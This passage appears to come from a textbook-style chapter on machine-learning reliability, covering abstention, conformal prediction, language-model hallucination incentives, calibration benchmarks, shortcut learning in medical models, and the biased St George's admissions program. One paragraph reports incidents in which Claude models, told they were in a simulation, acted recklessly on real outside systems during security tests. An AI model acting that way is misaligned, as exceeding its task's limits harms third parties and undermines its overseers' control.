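| Threshold | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate among answers |
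|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5 | 17.5% |
| 75% | 80% | 8.5 | 10.6% |
| 90% | 50% | 2.5 | 5.0% |

A hospital that reported only the 5 per cent error rate would hide that doctors had to handle half the cases themselves. The rule is also only as reliable as the system's confidence scores, and the broken instrument's reading passes every threshold in the table.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least as often as the user specifies, even if the model isn't calibrated. Suppose a hospital will accept a set that omits the true diagnosis 10 per cent of the time, and has 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records the builders didn't use in training.

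1. For each of the 99, the hospital runs the model and computes a score $s = 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth came as a surprise.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and here 100 × 0.9 is 90.
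3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 per cent. A patient with probabilities of 60 per cent for emphysema, 25 per cent for asthma and 15 per cent spread over several other diseases gets a list of two, emphysema and asthma. The hospital might let the program report a single diagnosis without review and send longer lists to a doctor.

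The proof is short. Add the new patient's score for the true diagnosis to the other 99. If the new patient is the same sort of case as the rest, that score is equally likely to come in any of the 100 positions. The list contains the true diagnosis whenever the score is in one of the lowest 90, so

$$P(\text{true diagnosis is on the list}) \geq 0.9$$

The guarantee holds even with a bad model, but the lists get longer, so much of the practical work goes into improving the scores. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.68 to 0.83 for its score on six sets of questions, compared with 0.50 to 0.70 for a common measure of how predictable the generated text was to the model.

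The proof requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The exact condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the order of all 100 patients would not change any probabilities. A case the system was not built for violates this condition. For the faulty reading of 50, the procedure would return a list containing only "disease", and if a patient's real illness is not among the model's possible answers, no list can include it. Conformal prediction is therefore poor at detecting unfamiliar cases, although it controls errors well on familiar ones.

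The 90 per cent is also an average over everyone. Suppose nine-tenths of the patients belong to one group, whose lists contain the right diagnosis 92 per cent of the time, while the figure for the remaining tenth is 72 per cent. The overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.90$$

The hospital has met its target, yet the error rate is 28 per cent in the smaller group and 8 per cent in the larger one. Calibrating each group separately would give each its own guarantee, but the hospital would need about 990 patients to find 99 from the smaller group. The error rate is also averaged over lists of different lengths, so lists with only one diagnosis could be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time if longer lists are wrong less often.

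### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but its training may discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why models confidently state falsehoods.

Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned, but if it has learned to imitate text, it will still tend to produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

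Later training could teach the model to abstain, and the second part explains why this hasn't fully worked. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the case $L = 0$ in the formula above. The threshold is then zero, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and models, so they tend to favour models that guess.

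OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

The argument establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested part of the mechanism. Four commercial models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent and its wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy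 would have rejected the change. When the instructions stated how the test would score mistakes and abstentions, versions of the same method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to print their scoring rule beside each question. They concede that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. The models also followed stated thresholds poorly. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four still scored lower than a model that never answered.

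Smaller models may not follow the threshold at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75 per cent, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording of the instructions and hardly at all to the threshold, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is weighing its chances of being right.

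Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to a recalibrated estimate of whether each answer was correct. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, the calibration again failed to carry over, and this method did worse at the 75 per cent threshold than adding the line about abstaining.

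### Calibration and abstention in 2026 models

Larger models do better at stating their confidence, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

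$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mostly because it was overconfident about spatial puzzles and exact wording in books. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to be underconfident, which is usually the safer mistake. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so some of the gap between models reflects how many questions they got right.

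*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers newer models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, which implies that it got about 12 per cent wrong and gave no full answer to about 9 per cent. When the test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm has since removed the easiest questions, which lowered most models' scores, so the real progress is probably larger than the rise in scores.

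When Claude Fable 5.2 didn't give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 per cent. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would score zero.

The choice of model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer deducted three points instead of one, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. A hypothetical model that answered 60 per cent of questions correctly and 2 per cent incorrectly would then overtake it, with a score of 54.

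These tests measure whether a model recognises a question it can't answer, which is easier to score than whether it recognises that its circumstances have changed. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests, after being told they were in a simulation. It concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no single root cause. One model accepted that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise.

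## Learned models that rely on misleading patterns

A detector for unfamiliar cases can't catch a model's errors on familiar ones. Learned models often rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. In a well-known medical example from the 1990s, a program in a University of Pittsburgh project learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

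### Predicting who could recover at home

Pneumonia accounted for more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Some of these patients could have taken antibiotics at home, which costs far less and is usually more comfortable. The Pittsburgh group wanted a program that would help doctors identify those patients.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, 9,847 to fit the models and 4,352 to test them. Each record contained 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray results, and showed whether the patient had died in hospital. About 11 per cent of the patients had died.

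The eight methods were logistic regression, a neural network, a rule learner, a simple Bayesian classifier, a type of decision tree, two methods for learning belief networks, and a nearest-neighbour method that looked up the 400 most similar past patients. The researchers used each model to select the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When each model selected about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of those selected had died. When the models selected between 10 and 60 per cent, their error rates differed by at most one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues estimated that they would need at least 27,000 cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods, and more than 2 million for some comparisons.

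The neural network was probably the most accurate model, but not by much. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that its AUC on these data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. The paper also mentions a much wider lead, 0.86 against 0.77, on a second data set. Those figures match *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), in which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues fitted 11 models to only 1,601 patients and predicted severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. Their logistic regression scored 0.774 when fitted to all of these patients but 0.829 when fitted to only 800, possibly because of how it selected its variables. A simple Bayesian model scored 0.851, not significantly below the network's 0.863.

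### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. It generated a large set of IF–THEN rules from the records, and a second program chose among them. One rule classed patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1 per cent of the patients classed as low-risk to die. When the researchers counted a missed death as 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the rules met that target and classed 35 per cent of the test patients as low-risk.

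According to Caruana and colleagues, the learner also produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was true of the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the program was supposed to help decide who needed hospital treatment, and without that treatment asthmatics would have been in much more danger than other patients.

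Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients. The 100 with asthma go to intensive care, where 5 die. The other 900 go to an ordinary ward, where 99 die. The death rates are 5 and 11 per cent, so a model fitted to these records correctly learns that asthma goes with a lower risk of death. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6 per cent. If a quarter of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without hospital treatment, 25 of the next 100 will die instead of 5.

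The model estimates the first of these probabilities, but the decision depends on the second:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}) = 0.25$$

A test on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because the held-out asthmatics went to intensive care too.

Ambrosino and colleagues and, in 1997, Cooper and colleagues both acknowledged that their data covered only hospital patients. Both groups had to assume that the kinds of patients who rarely died in hospital would also rarely die at home, an assumption that fails for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital treatment would have produced better data, but Cooper and colleagues ruled it out as unethical.

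Faster care may not be the whole explanation. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* found fewer pneumonia deaths among women with chronic lung disease if they also had asthma, and suggests that hospitals may have admitted them with milder pneumonia. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among patients with severe sepsis, the 28-day death rate was 35 per cent lower in those with stable asthma, after adjustment for other differences. If doctors admit asthmatics with milder illness, the recorded death rate will fall even if their treatment is no better than other patients'. But the low rate would still depend on doctors' admission decisions, which the program was meant to change.

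### Why the team rejected the network

The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it because asthma was one of 63 inputs feeding into eight hidden units, and its effect was not contained in any single number.

The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as refitting the network without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues note that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. The team went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find its negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive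 value.

Because the models were so close in accuracy, this caution sacrificed very little of it. The choice would be harder if the unreadable model were much more accurate.

### Editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues later refitted the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model, which can follow curves that a logistic regression would miss but is still readable. It adds up a separate function for each input:

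$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age. Each $f_{ij}$ covers two inputs that interact, such as age and cancer. Cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The pneumonia model had 46 single-input terms and 10 two-input terms, and a doctor could look at a graph of each one. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

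In the graph for asthma, the condition again appeared to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* and found that a history of asthma appeared to lower the odds of death by 20 per cent, chronic lung disease by 18 per cent and chest pain by more than 30 per cent. For a patient whose estimated risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, a 20 per cent reduction in the odds lowers the estimate to 8.2 per cent, and setting the model's asthma term to zero restores it to 10 per cent.

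An expert could also set the asthma term above zero, but the records include no asthmatics treated at home, so they can't show how high to set it. Refitting the model without asthma as an input might not work either. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input can change the remaining graphs, so a related finding such as wheezing could take on part of asthma's effect.

Other patterns are harder to spot. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a very high level is a bad sign. Lengerich and colleagues found that the model gave pneumonia patients with levels above 5 milligrams per decilitre a lower risk of death than patients with less extreme levels. In intensive-care records from another hospital, the risk also fell at very high levels, where doctors used more dialysis. The effect became stronger over three decades as treatment improved, which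 suggests that better medicine can make hospital records more misleading as training data.

Checking a model by reading every graph takes time, and it works only if someone recognises a suspicious one. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the most important terms for three patients.

Additive models are much less useful for images and text. A doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how one pixel's brightness affects the risk, because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. Similarly, the word "asthma" has a different significance in "no history of asthma". A good model of images or text has to combine many inputs, so its behaviour can't be divided into separate curves that an expert can check.

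### The tank story

A popular story about an image classifier that relied on a misleading pattern is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

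The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many retellings, which differ on the decade, the country, the type of photograph and whether the giveaway was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. None of them leads back to a report of the experiment. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) found a 1992 version that called the story a "legend". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus repeated that version almost word for word in a book the same year, but left out that qualification.

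The tank story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled hearing a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks, and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Researchers at Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at about that time, but their image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

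In a similar story, a network distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The story leaves out that the researchers trained the bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice the fault.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documents a case of this in chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University's network. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at the other two institutions. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same places but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

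The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the other images from NIH, ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia fairly well, with an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue by changing the mix of training images. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in the images from one hospital as in those from the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals than a network trained on images with equal rates. It did not do better on images from Indiana. The lungs and the scanners were the same in both versions, so the extra accuracy very probably came from recognising the hospital.

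Researchers repeated the mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Many took their non-COVID images from a public collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5, as *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could score well by telling adults from young children. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* reproduced the very high published scores when the training and test images came from the same collection, but the scores were much lower when the images came from different collections.

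### Do large pretrained models still do this?

Models trained on far more varied images can still depend on such clues. The clearest recent evidence comes from pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on unlabelled microscope images, to which builders add a small classifier for each diagnosis. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and found that their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on them got the cancer type wrong, the mistakes could be traced to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

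Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models. For each small image, or tile, they compared its distance to tiles of the same kind of tissue from other hospitals with its distance to tiles of a different kind of tissue from its own hospital. If the different tissue is closer, the hospital influences the model's representation of that tile more than the biology does. The table gives results for some of the models on 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue. The accuracy figures give equal weight to each hospital or tissue type.

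| Model | Accuracy in identifying the hospital | Accuracy in identifying tumours | Tiles at least as close to the wrong tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 98.3% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 12.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 99.0% | 97.9% | 47.0% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 98.2% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 91.2% | 91.9% | 34.5% |

The pathology models in the table are about equally good at recognising tumours, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly separate them. Yet the hospital dominates about a tenth of the tiles in the least affected model and nearly all of them in the most affected. DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs, was less accurate on tumours than several of the specialist models but also less influenced by the hospital. On two other sets of images, the hospital had less influence on the typical tile,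 but it still dominated some tiles in all 20 models.

Correcting the images afterwards helps only partly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, who standardised the stain colours and adjusted the models' features to remove differences between hospitals. Performance still dropped from one hospital to another.

Models that answer questions about everyday images have similar faults. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a test with 124 kinds of misleading cue, such as the background against which an object usually appears. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers built the test from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong because of such cues, so the score is a poor guide to how often ordinary images cause these errors. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing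 Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats reliance on backgrounds as an unsolved problem, and notes that existing tests often report only overall scores.

### Training against shortcuts

Overall scores can hide a shortcut because it works most of the time. Suppose a model is right on 98 per cent of the cases where the shortcut works, which make up 95 per cent of the total, and on 40 per cent of the rest:

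$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 95.1\%$$

Ordinary fitting minimises the total error, and improving the last 5 per cent of cases reduces that total only slightly. Most remedies give those cases more weight.

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. For example, one hospital might supply 300 X-rays with pneumonia and 700 without, and another 10 with and 990 without. If the builders keep only 10 images from each of these four groups, the hospital no longer predicts the disease, but they lose 1,960 of their 2,000 images. They can instead keep every image and give the rare ones more weight, but a large network may then memorise those 10.

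Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{h} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(h; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the procedure multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$ at each step, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets the step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.8, one step with $\eta = 1$ raises the second group's weight from 50 to 67 per cent.

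Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) barely helps if a large network can fit all its training examples perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the procedure has nothing left to correct, even if the network does badly on new cases from the smallest group. Group DRO worked much better when they stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights, which both keep the network from memorising the rare examples.

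Balancing and group DRO both require someone to identify the shortcut and label the groups. They also need training cases where the shortcut fails, which is why neither would have fixed the asthma rule. The model was accurate for the asthmatics in the records, so giving them more weight would only have reinforced the pattern.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to retrain only the last layer, the part of a network that turns its internal features into an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that relied on backgrounds had often learned the right features as well. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced dataset made the networks rely more on those features, and did as well as more complicated methods on standard tests. Grisi and colleagues' results suggest that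 this could work in pathology, since every model they tested contained good information about tumours as well as about hospitals.

A more ambitious approach looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across settings. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed one version, which looks for features for which the same last layer is best in every setting. A mark left by one hospital's scanner would fail this test, because it predicts pneumonia only where the hospital has many cases. But with just two or three hospitals, a shortcut can look stable by chance. A genuine sign of disease can also fail, because the same shadow on a lung is more likely to mean pneumonia where the disease is more common.

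These methods have had trouble beating ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared several of them on seven collections of images, each time testing the model on a setting it had not seen. When every method was tuned with the same care, ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the best alternatives. The comparison used average accuracy in the new setting, which can miss failures on a minority group. Ordinary training often does badly on worst-group accuracy, but *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2022) found that balancing the groups did about as well as more elaborate methods and was faster and easier to tune. When the groups are known, balancing is probably the first thing to try.

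Some later results are more encouraging for builders who don't know which shortcut to expect. In *SpuriVerse*, further training on artificial images that illustrated many misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, and accuracy also improved on kinds of cue that the training had not covered. The COVID-19 researchers who compared collections of X-rays also got more consistent results when they fine-tuned a model on radiologists' annotations, but they still judged its performance underwhelming when they looked at hospital departments separately.

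## Bias learned from past decisions and poorly chosen targets

The pneumonia models learned a misleading pattern from records that correctly showed who had died. Labels can also record a person's decision, such as whether an admissions assessor thought an applicant worth interviewing. A model fitted to such labels learns to predict the decision, including any prejudice behind it. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that had this fault.

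### The admissions program at St George's

St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Its assessors rejected roughly three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first reading of the form mattered most. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this first reading. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped it would treat applicants more consistently than a panel of people did.

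Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and kept modifying the program to match their choices. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, *British Medical Journal*, 1988) reported that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. The program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

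Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist at the school, discovered this by chance in November 1986. He had written four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students, and received one reply, which did not answer the question. Then he passed an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. As Collier recalled more than thirty years later, he asked Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Evans explained that the school would interview an applicant who scored 19 and reject one who scored 37.

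A high score therefore counted against an applicant, although IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off. The size of the penalty is not in dispute, because the gap between Collier's two scores is 18, the sum of 15 and three.

Collier took the matter to Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school. According to City St George's' *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, the two men had published a paper that year on racial and sexual discrimination in admissions to London medical schools. They wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. Collier remembers writing the day after his discovery, while Lowry and Macpherson place the report to the Commission in December 1986.

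The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven, according to Hansard (1988). The Commission decided not to serve the school with a formal non-discrimination notice. The school scrapped the program, tried to trace people it might have harmed and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

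### Who knew, and how many people lost an interview

Lowry and Macpherson wrote that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the same number but applies it to non-Caucasian applicants in a single year. IEEE Spectrum puts the annual total of applicants at 2,500. Sixty is about 3 per cent of 2,000 applicants, but it equals roughly one in eight of the school's interviews, since the school interviewed only about 500 people. The share of non-Caucasian applicants who lost an interview must have been higher than 3 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many of them applied.

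The accounts also conflict over what the school knew. Younge reports the school's defence that it did not know the program included a racial element and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review noticed rules about names and places of birth, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these had only a marginal effect. Collier writes that a senior committee approved the program before its adoption, and that Evans raised concerns in 1984 and was told to keep them confidential. Collier also remembers Franglen responding "It used to be worse" when he came into the office during the discovery.

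Collier was a party to the dispute, but he cites an internal memo about the 1984 warning. Many of the staff were probably ignorant, and Lowry and Macpherson report that the Commission criticised them for it. It is much harder to believe that the school as a whole was ignorant.

### Written by hand, but fitted to decisions

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case under the heading "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem". It is less clear whether the program was a learned model. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the Commission's account that Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program accordingly. They contrast the program with current systems, which find correlations automatically, because Franglen consciously gave negative weights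 to being female and being non-Caucasian. Franglen himself told the school's reviewers that the rules came from data on past admissions.

Both descriptions can be true. Franglen typed in the weights, as the author of an expert system would, but he chose them to reduce the program's disagreement with past decisions. He was doing slowly, by himself, the same search that a training procedure carries out. Anyone who read the program could find the penalties, but they were there because the assessors had been marking these applicants down. Without the penalties, the program would have matched the assessors less closely. A modern training procedure given the same forms and decisions could arrive at similar weights without anyone deciding to include them.

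### Why agreement was the wrong test

In 1979 the school had both the computer and the human assessors grade that year's applicants. Much like testing a learned model on held-out examples, this showed that the program reproduced the assessors' grading well, but it couldn't show whether their grading was sound.

A rough calculation shows how little the agreement figure reveals about fairness. IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of gradings on which the program and the panel agreed, which is not quite the same as a correlation, but suppose it is the share of applicants who got the same decision from both. Take 2,000 applicants, 500 interviews and the upper estimate of 60 unfair refusals. Now imagine a program that copies the assessors perfectly except that it ignores sex and origin. It would interview the 60 applicants whom the assessors had unfairly refused. With the number of interviews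 fixed, it would also have to refuse 60 whom they had accepted. Its agreement with them would be

$$\frac{2000 - 60 - 60}{2000} = 94\%$$

So a completely fair version of the program could have scored 94 per cent, within the range that the real one achieved. Worse, a programmer who set out to raise the fair version's agreement above 94 per cent could do so only by putting the prejudice back in. (A program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the assessors 75 per cent of the time, so even as a measure of copying the figure is less impressive than it looks.)

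The school presumably wanted students who would become good doctors, and it could have tested the scores against students' later results. That would have been better but still incomplete, because the school had results only for students the assessors had admitted and could never learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

### A diverse intake and a provable case

The make-up of St George's student body did not suggest that the school discriminated. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and the highest share in Burke and Collier's survey of London schools was 16 per cent. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison more worrying than reassuring because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

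The intake was misleading, according to Younge, because 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian students. Many of these non-Caucasian students had got in on their grades after missing out in the main round. An audit of the student body would therefore have missed the discrimination. Detecting it required the success rate of each group of applicants, which nobody could calculate while the form did not ask about ethnic origin. Lowry and Macpherson noted that protecting minority applicants meant first identifying them. The Commission recommended adding a question about ethnic origin, and the national admissions bodies began collecting the information in 1990.

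Medical schools that used no program already faced statistical evidence of bias. Richards and McManus had followed 1,300 people who applied in 1981 and found that British applicants with non-European surnames were less likely to get a place, even after allowing for academic results and how late they applied. But such evidence shows a pattern across many decisions, and a school can always argue that it had other reasons for each one.

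Collier needed only two runs of the program to show its bias. He changed one applicant's sex and race, held everything else constant, and the decision reversed. Nobody can run this test on a human assessor, who would remember the form from the first reading and might not admit the reason for marking it down. Franglen's program extended the panel's discrimination to every application without variation, but its code also contained the proof of that discrimination.

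Collier's test worked because race and sex were explicit entries. Changing those two entries would have had no effect on a program that inferred race and sex from other details.

### Encoding an unequal law correctly

A program can also reproduce unequal treatment because its builders did exactly what they should have done. In 1983 a group of computer scientists translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules that a computer could apply to individual cases. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain how they did it. The rules for a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force were, in simplified form:

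1. The child is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, one of the parents is a British citizen or is settled in the country.
2. A woman is the parent of all her children.
3. A man is the parent only of his legitimate children.

A baby born in London in 1985 to an unmarried British mother and a visiting father is a citizen under rules 1 and 2. If the father is British and the mother is the visitor, the baby has no qualifying parent under rule 3. A later section of the Act allowed the parents' marriage to make a child legitimate, so the group had to add a date to every rule about parents.

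The rule disadvantaged unmarried fathers and their children, and many people would call it unfair. Parliament changed it for children born from July 2006. But if a programmer in 1983 had quietly treated mothers and fathers alike, the program would have wrongly told some families that their children were citizens. Agreement with the statute was the right test for this program because the statute determined who was a citizen. The assessors at St George's had no such authority, and the law already forbade what they were doing, so a program that faithfully copied their decisions reproduced illegal conduct.

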